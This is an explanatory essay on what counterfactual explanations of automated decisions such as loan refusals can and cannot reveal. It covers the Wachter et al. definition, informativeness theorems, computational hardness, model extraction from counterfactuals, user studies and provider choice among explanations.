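# The limits of counterfactual explanations: what they cannot show about how a system works, why it decides as it does, and whether it is statistically fair

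## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what was it designed to do?

A counterfactual explanation identifies facts about a person that, had they been different, would have changed an automated decision about that person. In the usual example, a bank's software denies a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her she would have received it if she had earned £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced this example and made this kind of explanation widely known. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), it has since become the standard approach in machine learning to helping people understand decisions made about them.

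The bank's software contains a model, a function that turns what the bank has recorded about a person into a score or a decision. The function is usually learned from data on past cases. Each recorded item, such as income, age or number of missed payments, is a feature. If every feature is one dimension of a space, each applicant is a point in it, and the decision boundary separates the points that get a loan from the points that do not. A counterfactual explanation describes a point on the other side of that boundary from the applicant. It is a local explanation because it explains one decision rather than the whole model.

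### The definition

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of this form: a model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. If those variables had instead been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, and all other variables had stayed the same, the model would have returned score p′. They say an ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible.

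In life, a person whose income rises by half has probably changed jobs, and may also be older and more experienced by then. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) point out in *counterfactuals*, a paper on software for producing these explanations, that a counterfactual about income implies a favourable prediction only if every other feature stays the same. They therefore consider counterfactuals that ignore cause and effect generally unsuitable as advice on what to do next.

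The definition also concerns the model, not the world. Wachter and colleagues adapted it from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. They changed this to a condition on any belief and whatever it is based on: if q were false, S would not believe p. In their example, someone trusts a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn. It can be true that he would not have trusted a Leo, even if star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. In the same way, "with £45,000 you would have had the loan" can be true of a bank's model even if income does not predict repayment at all.

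Any refused applicant has many counterfactuals. An income of £46,000 would presumably have worked as well as £45,000, and a slightly smaller rise combined with a smaller loan might have too. Most of the technical work is in choosing one. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) counts every input with a different output as a counterfactual, allows that there may be infinitely many, and uses a cost function to pick one.

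### How the search works

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the training data. Wachter and colleagues turn this procedure around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, looking for an altered applicant x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the real applicant, f with the subscript w is the model with its weights w, y′ is the output she wanted, and d measures the distance between x′ and x. The squared term is zero when the model's output for x′ equals y′, and grows as the output gets further from y′. λ sets how much weight the squared term has relative to the distance. In practice, one solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Because this closely resembles training, any optimiser that can train the model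 will generally work.

The search can, however, get stuck at a point that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall. In the paper, the search is therefore run from several random starting points and the best result is kept. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals. This method finds a nearby point but does not guarantee that it is the nearest.

For the distance they suggest

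$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

which adds up the absolute change in each feature k after dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD. To get the MAD of income, take the median income in the data, work out how far each person's income lies from it, and take the median of those gaps. The division puts pounds and years on one scale. Suppose the MAD is £10,000 for income and three years for time in the current job. The rise from £30,000 to £45,000 then costs 1.5, exactly as much as four and a half more years in the job. A few very rich applicants hardly disturb a median, which is why the authors prefer it to the more familiar standard deviation.

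Adding up absolute changes rather than squared ones also tends to produce explanations that mention few features. In an invented example, an applicant needs ten more points, and each MAD of extra income adds two points while each MAD of extra savings adds one. Getting all ten points from income takes five MADs, so the sum of absolute changes is 5. Any shift towards savings makes that sum larger, so the search changes only income. The sum of squared changes is 25 for income alone but 16 + 4 = 20 for four MADs of income and two of savings, so a search using squared changes alters both. In the paper's trial on law-school records, the absolute version left students' earlier grades unchanged where the squared versions had altered them.

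Wachter and colleagues wanted short explanations because these are easier to communicate. But the shortness comes largely from their distance measure. A model that uses two hundred features can still yield a counterfactual that names one of them. They offer the measure only as a sensible first choice, which others should refine for the task and the people concerned.

Researchers in image recognition use much the same computation to find adversarial perturbations, the smallest changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues describe one version as "a counterfactual by a different name". The changes are often too faint to see, and the altered image seems to fall slightly outside the range of real photographs. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that explanations of decisions about images would have to wait for more research. To be useful as an explanation,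 x′ has to be a case that could occur, as well as being close to the original, and later methods address this. The desirable properties listed by Dandl and colleagues include reaching the desired output, staying close to the original, changing few features, plausibility (the altered case resembles real ones) and actionability (it leaves alone what nobody can change, such as country of birth). They also include respect for cause and effect, which most methods disregard because the causal structure is rarely known.

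### Three aims, and the case for a minimal form

Wachter and colleagues judged explanations by what the recipient could do with them, and set three aims: to help a person understand why a model reached its decision, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what she could change to get a better result under the same model. Huang and Grote distinguish the last two by time. Contestation means challenging a past decision to have someone review or reverse it, while recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time.

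A counterfactual can help an applicant contest a decision. If she learns that her income tipped it, she can check whether the bank has her income right. Otherwise she might have to look through tens of thousands of records for a mistake. A counterfactual can also support recourse by indicating whether it is worth applying again after a pay rise, provided the bank has not replaced the model. "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" proposes that firms might freeze the model for that person, or promise by contract to honour the counterfactual for a set period. It also acknowledges that a rise that comes with a change of career may alter other features and make the advice unreliable.

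Understanding is the hardest of the three aims to define. According to the article, a counterfactual provides "some of the rationale" of a decision. In an interview shortly afterwards, *Could Counterfactuals Explain Algorithmic Decisions Without Opening the Black Box?* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and colleagues, 2018), the researchers differed somewhat on how much. Wachter said that counterfactuals "don't explain why something happened, but they explain what happened", while Russell called them a major step forward in answering "why". Mittelstadt probably reconciled these views when he said that it depends on what one means by "why". He thought that people should ask why a system considers income at all while they are designing and deploying it. Which facts led to a particular refusal is a smaller question, which a counterfactual partly answers.

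The article is part of a dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Counterfactuals were meant to be a form of explanation that firms would have few reasons to refuse. A model's internal logic is hard to convey because the leading neural networks of the time chained together more than a thousand functions with over ten million adjustable numbers, and human working memory holds about seven items. Firms also want to protect trade secrets, keep the data of people in their training sets private, and stop applicants from gaming the system. A counterfactual discloses no code, weights or other people's data, and the applicant needs no technical knowledge to understand it. The "black box" of the title stays closed to the applicant but not to whoever searches for the counterfactual, because the article's method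 relies on working out how the model's output responds to small changes in the input.

Wachter and colleagues also thought counterfactuals were better than the main alternative, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model, often a straight line, to the complex model's behaviour around one case. They tried this alternative on a curve with a single input, looking for the value that would bring the score down to −10. The answer depended on how much of the curve the line was fitted to. One line gave an input of −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. Another gave an input near 0.9, which was a local peak. The counterfactual gave 2.15, which was correct. The test favours the counterfactual, because finding an input that produces a chosen score is what a counterfactual does. Wachter and colleagues concede that a counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know the slope at her own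 position.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, accept that counterfactual explanations have most of these advantages. They liken them to the "principal reason" notices that United States credit laws have long required, because both pick out a few features and withhold the rest. They also warn that such explanations are far more complex and subjective than they appear.

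Industry still took up the idea quickly. Google built counterfactuals into its What-If Tool, a program for examining models, in September 2018, and the British data protection regulator drew on the work for its guidance. This account comes from *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, which the University of Oxford wrote to demonstrate the influence of its own research.

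### An earlier and more cautious version

The basic idea is older than the loan example. Martens and Provost (2011) developed it for text in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*. They define an explanation as a set of words such that deleting all of them changes a document's class, but deleting only some does not. Their main application was advertising, where firms want to keep their ads off objectionable pages. In one example, the software stopped classifying a web page as adult content once six words were deleted, including "erotic", "adult" and "welcome". "Welcome" mattered because adult sites often open by welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this as the closest machine learning work to theirs, but saw no easy way to extend it from deleting words to features such as income, which can take any value in a range.

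In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, the journal version, Martens and Provost also wrote that their method was not meant for applications where people must understand every decision a system might make, often before anyone approves it for use. Their example was credit scoring, which is also where the best-known counterfactual explanation now comes from.

### What the authors conceded

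In their conclusion, Wachter and colleagues call their own proposal, the counterfactual, a minimal form of explanation and name three purposes for which it may fall short.

A counterfactual explanation does not show system functionality, that is, how the model behaves in general. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a man earning £30,000 who learns that he would have got a loan if he earned £35,000. He assumes that any higher income would also qualify, but the model might refuse him above £40,000 because of a change in tax bracket. The explanation was true, but he drew a general rule from a single point.

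Another is understanding the rationale of a decision, meaning the rule the system applied and the reasons that could justify it. The applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough does not learn why the threshold is set there, or why income should count.

The remaining purpose is testing for fairness or racial bias. The law restricts treating people differently on the basis of protected attributes, such as race and sex. A model can also pick up a protected attribute indirectly through a proxy, a feature that carries information about it, as a postcode does about race in a segregated city. Finding out whether a model disadvantages a group requires comparing many decisions, and a counterfactual concerns only one. Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual can still sometimes reveal that race affected an individual decision, as some of those from their law-school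 data did. They expected large-scale statistical analysis to be better at detecting systematic bias than any explanation of single decisions.

The authors hedge their concessions about functionality and rationale, writing that counterfactuals "may be insufficient in themselves", but they state flatly that counterfactuals do not provide statistical evidence. They then call for continued work on more general forms of explanation and interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs), to increase accountability and to check that systems are fair and function properly. Wachter repeated the point in the interview, adding that the "why" question remains necessary for the safety of systems in sensitive areas. The paper's conclusion covers the limits in two sentences and does not specify how far each one extends.

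## How much do counterfactuals reveal about how a system works?

Suppose the model in the loan example looks only at income, and £45,000 is the nearest income it would have accepted. The applicant, who earns £30,000, cannot tell from the explanation whether the model approves everyone who earns £45,000 or more or, like the model with the tax bracket, also has an upper limit, say £50,000, because she would receive the same decision and explanation either way. She therefore cannot tell a friend who earns £60,000 whether he would get the loan, since he would be approved only if there is no upper limit.

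What she can infer also depends on whether £45,000 has been proved to be the nearest income that changes the decision. If it has, it is a strong counterfactual. Since £45,000 is £15,000 above her income, the model must refuse applications at every income between £15,000 and £45,000. She learns nothing about incomes below £15,000 or above £45,000. Without that proof, it is a weak counterfactual, and she knows the decisions only for £30,000 and £45,000. An income of £40,000 might also have been enough, and £46,000 might not be.

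People can mean two things by knowing how a model works, and one of them is being able to say what it would decide about someone else. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) adopts a distinction from earlier research between functional understanding, which is enough to operate a thing, and structural understanding, which covers how and why it operates. Knowing that flipping a switch turns on the light is functional understanding, while explaining the circuit takes structural understanding. A counterfactual contains nothing about a model's internal mechanism, which is the subject of mechanistic interpretability. The open question is how much functional understanding a counterfactual provides.

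### Which models does an explanation rule out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, measure how much an explanation reveals by which models it lets the recipient rule out. Suppose an applicant knows in advance only that the bank's model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as the class of all decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of questions like "is income above £40,000?". Once she has her decision, she can rule out every model in the class that would have given her a different one, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Once she also has the explanation, she can rule out the models for which it would be false, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

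It is not enough that the explanation removes some models. Take an explanation that consists of the slope of the score at the applicant's position. The score of a decision tree moves in steps, so this slope is zero almost everywhere. Learning that it is zero excludes the trees with a step exactly where she stands, but a tree with a step one penny away survives, and she is no wiser about anyone else. Günther and colleagues therefore look at other cases. They draw a random sample $S$ of other applicants and write $\mathcal{F}|_S$ for all the patterns of outputs that models in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce on that sample. An explanation is informative if, for some sample size,

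$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

If we draw a group of people at random, there is some chance that the explanation lets her rule out a pattern of outputs for them that she couldn't rule out before.

An explanation meets this definition if it excludes even a single pattern in a tiny neighbourhood. The definition only separates informative explanations from uninformative ones, without measuring how much anyone has learned. The paper therefore treats informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

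### Weak counterfactuals, strong counterfactuals and simple models

Theorem 8.1 of the paper applies this test to counterfactuals for yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that features can take any numerical value and that every region of the feature space has some chance of containing an applicant.

Weak counterfactuals are uninformative, for every model and almost every applicant, if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of some depth, a continuous function or a differentiable one. The proof relies on how flexible these classes are. Consider any thousand other applicants and any pattern of decisions about them that was possible before the explanation. A sufficiently deep tree can place each of the thousand, the woman on £30,000 and the counterfactual at £45,000 in separate small boxes, and assign any output to each box. Some tree therefore produces the chosen pattern and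 also agrees with the explanation. Since this works for every pattern, the explanation excludes none. Continuous and differentiable functions can similarly fit any finite set of points.

With simple models, weak counterfactuals become informative. The depth of a decision tree is the largest number of tests it applies before reaching a decision, and a tree of depth $K$ can sort applicants into at most $2^K$ groups. If the bank's tree applies a single test to income, the cut must fall between the refusal at £30,000 and the approval at £45,000, so everyone above £45,000 gets the loan and everyone below £30,000 does not. If it applies two tests in a row, it can have four income bands. The applicant can then exclude a tree that approves at £15,000, refuses at £20,000, approves at £25,000 and refuses at £30,000, because the approval at £45,000 would need a fifth band. She cannot exclude the narrow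 rule under which approvals stop at £50,000, which needs only three. The explanation is now informative in the technical sense, but her friend's prospects are as uncertain as before.

Weak counterfactuals are also informative for Lipschitz functions, whose score can change by at most a fixed amount $L$ per unit of distance, provided the recipient learns the score at the counterfactual too. Say the model approves any score above zero, the score at £45,000 is 0.2, and the score can change by at most 0.1 for each £1,000. Then everyone within £2,000 of £45,000 must also get the loan. In general, the guarantee extends to a distance of the score divided by $L$. Searches usually look for the smallest possible change, so they end up close to the decision boundary, where the score is barely above zero and the guaranteed region is therefore very small.

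Strong counterfactuals pass the test for all three of the rich classes. As with the incomes between £15,000 and £45,000, every point closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must share her decision, and some of the other applicants may fall in that region. With several features, the region includes combinations of changes. Under the distance measure and spreads of the earlier example, the rise to £45,000 was a distance of 1.5. A person who earns £35,000 and has two more years in the job than the applicant is only about 1.17 away from her, so if £45,000 is a strong counterfactual, the model refuses that person as well. The applicant therefore learns which smaller improvements would not have helped, but she still knows only one point that the model would approve.

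Günther and colleagues' Theorem 10.1 shows that wherever a single weak counterfactual is uninformative, any finite number of them is uninformative too. The same construction works because a deep tree can draw a box around each counterfactual.

The paper reaches similar results for three other kinds of local explanation. Gradients, the slopes mentioned above, are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but become informative when the slope cannot change abruptly. SHAP, a popular method that divides a score among the features, is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. Anchors are rules such as "income below £40,000 and two missed payments", together with the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision. They behave like SHAP unless that share is exactly 100%, in which case they mark out a region where the decision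 is known, much as a strong counterfactual does.

These theorems set a strict standard. If the model could be a tree of any depth, even observing its decisions on a thousand applicants would not strictly rule out any decision about the next one. Anyone who tests a model on a sample assumes that it is less erratic than that. Similarly, a recipient who draws a general conclusion from a weak counterfactual relies on an assumption about how simple the model is, which the explanation does not supply. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest also telling people how complex or how stable the model is. They accept that uninformative explanations can serve as rough guides when engineers explore data or debug code, but they worry about legal and safety-critical settings, where people expect conclusions they can depend on.

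### Why guarantees of nearness are scarce

A bank might provide strong counterfactuals, which are informative even for complicated models, but they can be hard to find. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects proven results about the difficulty of this task. For a single linear rule or decision tree, an algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual in a time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. For common ReLU neural networks, and for ensembles that combine many trees or networks, the task is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For models that decide by comparing an applicant with the most similar past cases, the difficulty depends on the distance measure. With continuous features, the search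 is fast for straight-line distance and hard for the sum of absolute changes, the kind of measure that Wachter and colleagues preferred.

Artelt and colleagues prove that even finding a counterfactual guaranteed to be almost the nearest is intractable in the worst case. They study the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but restrict it to features with two values, such as owning a home or not. Unless every problem in the class NP has a fast algorithm, no fast algorithm can guarantee a combined penalty for mismatch and distance within a factor of $2^n$ of the smallest possible one, where $n$ is the size of the model. This remains true if $n^2$, or any other polynomial in $n$, replaces $n$ in the exponent. The result holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, for averages of decision trees and for models based on similar past cases.

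These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular bank's model may be much easier. They also do not cover features that vary continuously, such as income, for which the paper describes the question as largely unexplored. In their work on copying models, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal did use exact nearest counterfactuals for trained random forests, which belong to the hard category because they are ensembles of trees. Günther and colleagues therefore go somewhat too far when they write that counterfactuals are not strong in any practical implementation. Their remark does fit the common tools, which either follow the slope of the score or repeatedly combine and select candidate answers, and which stop at a good result without proving that it is the best. Artelt and colleagues think the field should mostly accept this and aim for counterfactuals with reasonable properties instead of optimal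 ones.

Guaranteeing a counterfactual's nearness takes little computation mainly for models that are simple enough to explain in other ways. For example, a bank that uses a short linear scorecard could publish it. Günther and colleagues begin their paper with a similar suspicion, that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple.

The applicant also has to know about a guarantee to use it. She cannot tell from "With £45,000 you would have had the loan" whether the counterfactual is strong or weak, and a firm that can choose among several valid counterfactuals need not send the nearest. To treat the one she receives as strong, she would need to know that it is the nearest and how the firm measured distance.

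### When one counterfactual gives away the whole rule

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) prove in *XAudit* that a single query is enough to tell whether a linear model uses a particular feature, if the firm that runs the model returns the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance. Their auditor may not see the model but can send the firm invented cases and receive a decision and an explanation for each. She might want to know whether the model ever responds to home postcode, which may act as a proxy for race. Without explanations, she could send pairs of cases that differ only in postcode and see whether the decisions differ. If postcode changes the decision in one pair out of a hundred, she would need about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

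A small example shows why. Let a bank compute

$$\text{score} = 2 \cdot \text{income} + \text{savings}$$

in suitable units, and approve anyone who scores at least 8. An applicant with income 1 and savings 1 scores 3. The points that score exactly 8 form a straight line, and the shortest way to a line is at right angles to it. That route leads to an income of 3 and savings of 2. Income has risen by 2 and savings by 1, the same ratio as the two weights. Anyone who knows that the rule is linear can now reconstruct it completely: the changes give the weights, up to a common scale, and putting the new point into the formula gives the threshold, since 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. If savings had carried no weight, the counterfactual would have left them alone.

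If we now measure distance by adding up the absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, the nearest counterfactual changes only income, which has the larger weight. It raises income to 3.5 and leaves savings at 1. The explanation therefore omits savings, although they count in every decision. A bank that ignores savings and approves whenever 2 × income reaches 7 would give the same counterfactual. So would a bank that penalises savings and approves whenever 2 × income minus savings reaches 6. The applicant can infer that a unit of savings moves the score by no more than a unit of income does, but she cannot tell whether savings help her, harm her or make no difference. Yet this is a strong counterfactual, and an informative one by Günther and colleagues' definition.

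In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that how much a counterfactual reveals about a linear model depends on how distance is measured. Under straight-line distance, or any other measure that varies smoothly, one nearest counterfactual determines the boundary, however many features the model has, and one ordinary decision shows which side of it means approval. The sum of absolute changes makes explanations easiest to read, but each counterfactual then reveals comparatively little, and their procedure needs one more counterfactual than there are features, so 21 for a model with twenty. These results assume that every feature can take any value, which real application forms do not allow. They extend to logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, and the researchers note that rules in fields such as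 banking often restrict the use of non-linear models.

Part of the auditor's conclusion holds even if the model is not linear. If we undo the change in savings in the counterfactual with income 3 and savings 2, we get income 3 and savings 1. This point is closer to the applicant, so if the counterfactual is strong, the model must refuse it. Two people who differ only in savings then get different decisions, which proves that the model uses savings for at least some applicants. The same argument applies to every feature that a strong counterfactual changes, whatever the model. It fails for weak counterfactuals, which may include unnecessary changes. A recipient can infer that the model does not use a feature the counterfactual leaves unchanged only if the model is linear and the distance measure is suitable.

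The finding also depends on the kind of explanation. Yadav and colleagues show that for linear models, the least helpful anchors give the auditor no information beyond the decisions. For decision trees, an explanation can list the conditions the tree checked in a case, and the number of queries an auditor may need then grows with the size of the tree. In their main analysis, they assume that the firm answers truthfully.

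### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

Most models are not linear, but part of the geometry still holds. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that when the boundary is a smooth curve, the line from an applicant to her nearest counterfactual still meets the boundary at a right angle. Each nearest counterfactual therefore gives one point on the boundary and the boundary's direction there. With enough of them, one can approximate the whole curve by short straight pieces.

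How many are enough depends heavily on the number of features. For a model with $d$ features whose region of approval is convex, meaning that it has no dents, Dissanayake and Dutta show that the expected error shrinks with the number of queries $n$ like

$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

Halving the error takes twice as many queries with three features and about a thousand times as many with 21. The formula describes how the error falls when the number of queries is large, and it measures error over all possible combinations of features, including some that no real person has. In the paper's simulations, the error fell faster than this.

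Experiments with realistic data are more encouraging for learning a model from outside. Researchers query a model, train a copy on the answers, and measure fidelity, the share of test cases on which the copy and the original agree. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) were the first to do this with counterfactuals, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. They trained neural networks on three public datasets to predict different outcomes: earning more than $50,000 a year from US census records, reoffending from Florida criminal records (COMPAS), and default from Taiwanese credit card records. The counterfactuals came from an ordinary search tool that does not guarantee nearness. The table gives the copies' fidelity when the copier knew the type of network and had data like the original's. The last column gives the fidelity of copies made from decisions alone, with many more queries.

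| Dataset | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 89.0% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 94.2% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 87.1% | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 71.4% (1,192 queries) |
| Credit default | 97.1% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

Knowing what the data looked like mattered more to the copies made with counterfactuals than knowing the type of network, which made little difference. When Aïvodji and colleagues sent census queries that combined features arbitrarily, fidelity was only about 85% after 1,000 queries. Fidelity figures also need a baseline. If a model refuses nine applicants in ten, a copy that refuses everybody agrees with it 90% of the time, so a fidelity of 97% can be less impressive than it looks.

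Later work needs fewer queries. Dissanayake and Dutta obtained counterfactuals only for people the model had refused, as a real lender would provide them. After 400 queries, their copies of the models agreed with the originals on 94% to 99% of test cases across four datasets, and on 91% to 96% of artificial cases spread evenly over the feature space. They also found that models whose scores change more gradually are easier to copy. This fits the theory, because each known point reveals more about nearby points when the model can't change abruptly.

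The kind of counterfactual also matters, though not always in the way the linear example suggests. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, copies made with 200 queries had 96% fidelity whether the counterfactuals were the nearest in straight-line distance or changed few features. Fidelity was 82% with one method designed to make counterfactuals resemble real applicants, probably because most such methods place the counterfactual well inside the region of approval, where it gives less information about the boundary's location. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) also reports that the quality of the counterfactuals strongly affects the copy's fidelity. In *RECAST* (2026), a new copying method had higher fidelity than its rivals with only 100 and 150 queries. When the researchers added noise to the test cases, every method's fidelity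 fell, and the disagreements were most pronounced near the decision threshold.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), by Khouna and co-authors, presents a method that uses counterfactuals guaranteed to be the nearest to the input to copy a decision tree or an ensemble of trees exactly. The copy agrees with the original on every possible input, and the method needs fewer queries than earlier, less exact methods. Khouna and colleagues regard this as a security problem for firms, and suggest that firms limit or monitor requests for such counterfactuals.

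Copies can reach 95% fidelity even though any number of weak counterfactuals is uninformative about complex models, because the two findings concern different things. Theorem 10.1 is about what a recipient can exclude with certainty when the model might be anything in a very rich class. Fidelity is an average over typical cases, for models that engineers trained on ordinary data and that turned out much simpler than the class allows. If only 2% of applicants earn more than £50,000, a copy that confuses the open-ended rule starting at £45,000 with the narrow one stopping at £50,000 has a fidelity of 98%, but it is wrong about every one of those high earners. No finite set of weak counterfactuals strictly excludes an exception of this kind somewhere. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave for future research a version of their framework in which people exclude models with high probability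 instead of certainty.

The experiments show that a few hundred counterfactuals can reveal roughly how a model treats most people. The theorem is a reason for caution when judging how it treats a particular unusual person, because a high average does not indicate where the remaining errors lie. Neither result is much help to an ordinary applicant, who receives one explanation and is not training a copy of the model. Dissanayake and Dutta do mention that applicants could pool their explanations to estimate their chances before they apply.

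### Do people predict a model better after seeing counterfactuals?

People do not reason like a copying algorithm, so experiments are needed to find out whether reading a counterfactual helps them understand the model. Surprisingly few such experiments exist. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

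In their own study, 127 participants predicted the verdicts of an invented app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five features: units drunk, time spent drinking, body weight, sex, and whether the stomach was full or empty. Participants first predicted the app's verdict on 40 people and saw the correct answer after each one. A group of 41 also saw a counterfactual, for instance that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another 43 saw a causal explanation, for instance that John was over the limit because he had drunk four units, and the remaining 43 saw only the verdict. Everyone then predicted the verdicts on 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

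Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since half of the cases were over the limit. The difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003) but small, at about two more correct answers in forty, and it did not grow between the phases. The causal group did not differ reliably from either. Participants improved with practice only on questions about sex and stomach fullness, which have two possible values, and they did so whichever explanation they had seen. They did not improve on units, weight or time, the features most like income or debt.

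The conditions were favourable in several ways. The app used a fixed formula in which each extra drink always pushes the result in the same direction, so it had nothing like the loan rule that stops at £50,000. Participants also saw forty counterfactuals, whereas a refused borrower usually sees one. But they were volunteers judging strangers, and a borrower might study her own explanation more carefully.

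Participants who received counterfactual explanations reported more satisfaction and trust than those who received causal explanations, although the two groups' predictions were about equally accurate. Average satisfaction scores were 27.8 in the counterfactual group and 22.8 in the causal group, and average trust scores were 26.2 and 20.2. The control group's ratings fell in between and did not differ reliably from the counterfactual group's. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Participants who received contrastive rules, which explain why the app gave one recommendation and not another, felt they understood the app better than a control group did. However, they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

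## Who decides which counterfactual a person receives?

Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for every £1,000 they earn and five points for every year in their current job, and takes away one point for every £1,000 they want to borrow. Anyone with at least 35 points gets the loan. An applicant who earns £30,000, started her job two years ago and asks for £20,000 has 30 + 10 − 20 = 20 points, and the bank refuses her. It could truthfully tell her any of these things:

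- With an income of £45,000, you would have received the loan.
- With five years in your current job, you would have received the loan.
- If you had asked for £5,000, you would have received the loan.

Each change supplies the missing 15 points, but each would give her a different picture of the bank. If she hears only about income, she will probably think the bank lends to people who earn enough. If she hears only about her job, she may think it looks for steady employment. If she hears only about the loan, she may think it considers her reliable but the sum too large. The actual rule combines all three features, and many mixtures of smaller changes would also have been enough. The bank mostly chooses among the possible changes in advance, when it sets up the software that searches for counterfactuals.

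### How the software's settings select an explanation

Many searches look for the smallest change, so their result depends on how they measure size. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) in the bank's data, which makes the result depend on that data too. Suppose the MAD is again £10,000 for income, three years for time in the job and £5,000 for the size of the loan. Earning £15,000 more then counts as a change of 1.5, three more years in the job as 1, and borrowing £15,000 less as 3, so the applicant is told about her time in the job. Another lender might use the same scoring rule but have customers whose time in their jobs varies less, with a MAD of a year and a half. The three extra years would then count as 2, and the same applicant would be told about her income instead. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar case, in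 which a year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, though neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for the applicant.

If the first lender used straight-line distance instead, it would tell her that she needed all three changes together, with about £4,300 more income, 23 more months in her job and a loan about £1,100 smaller.

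Banks can also exclude features from the search for counterfactuals. A bank might exclude time in the job because nobody can speed it up, but then the applicant does not learn that she could simply wait.

Most methods also try to satisfy several criteria, and someone has to decide how to combine them. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) took one case from each of two datasets and looked for counterfactuals that were close to it and in regions where real cases are common. They tried a weighted sum of the two criteria, each criterion with a limit on the other, and each criterion alone. The resulting counterfactuals were scattered across the data. Two cases are only an illustration. Laugel and colleagues also observe that researchers usually defend their choice of criteria at length but rarely defend how they combine them.

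Even with fixed settings, the explanation may vary, because some algorithms search partly at random. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) cites evidence that several of these algorithms return different counterfactuals when rerun on the same case and model.

### How much do the algorithms disagree?

Goethals and colleagues give the example of a refused applicant from a dataset of Australian credit applications with 14 features. They refer to ten algorithms but list nine, one of which found no counterfactual for this applicant. The counterfactuals from the other eight changed the following features.

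| Algorithm | Features changed |
|---|---|
| SEDC | bank account |
| DiCE | other investments |
| CBR | bank account, residence time |
| NICE, set to change few features | residence time, job status, employment time, savings account |
| NICE, set to stay close | the same four, and age |
| NICE, set for plausibility | seven features |
| NICE, without further optimisation | eight features |
| WIT | all 14 features |

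All eight explanations are true of the model, but the SEDC and DiCE explanations have no features in common. The CBR explanation includes an unnecessary change to the applicant's residence time, since SEDC found that changing the bank account alone would have reversed the decision. Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider could bring any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. In this example, that is true only because WIT returns the closest real case with a different outcome, and that person happened to differ from the applicant in every feature.

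Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured the problem on a much larger scale. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets. They used ten counterfactual algorithms, plus SHAP and anchors for comparison, to explain 200 decisions by each model, producing 192,000 explanations. For each decision, they calculated the share of features that at least one explanation left out and the share that at least one included.

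A provider with all ten counterfactual algorithms available could, on average, leave out 99.6% of the features for both random forests and neural networks. It could include 62.1% of the features for random forests and 63.3% for neural networks, though this share ranged from about 20% on one dataset to 100% on several others.

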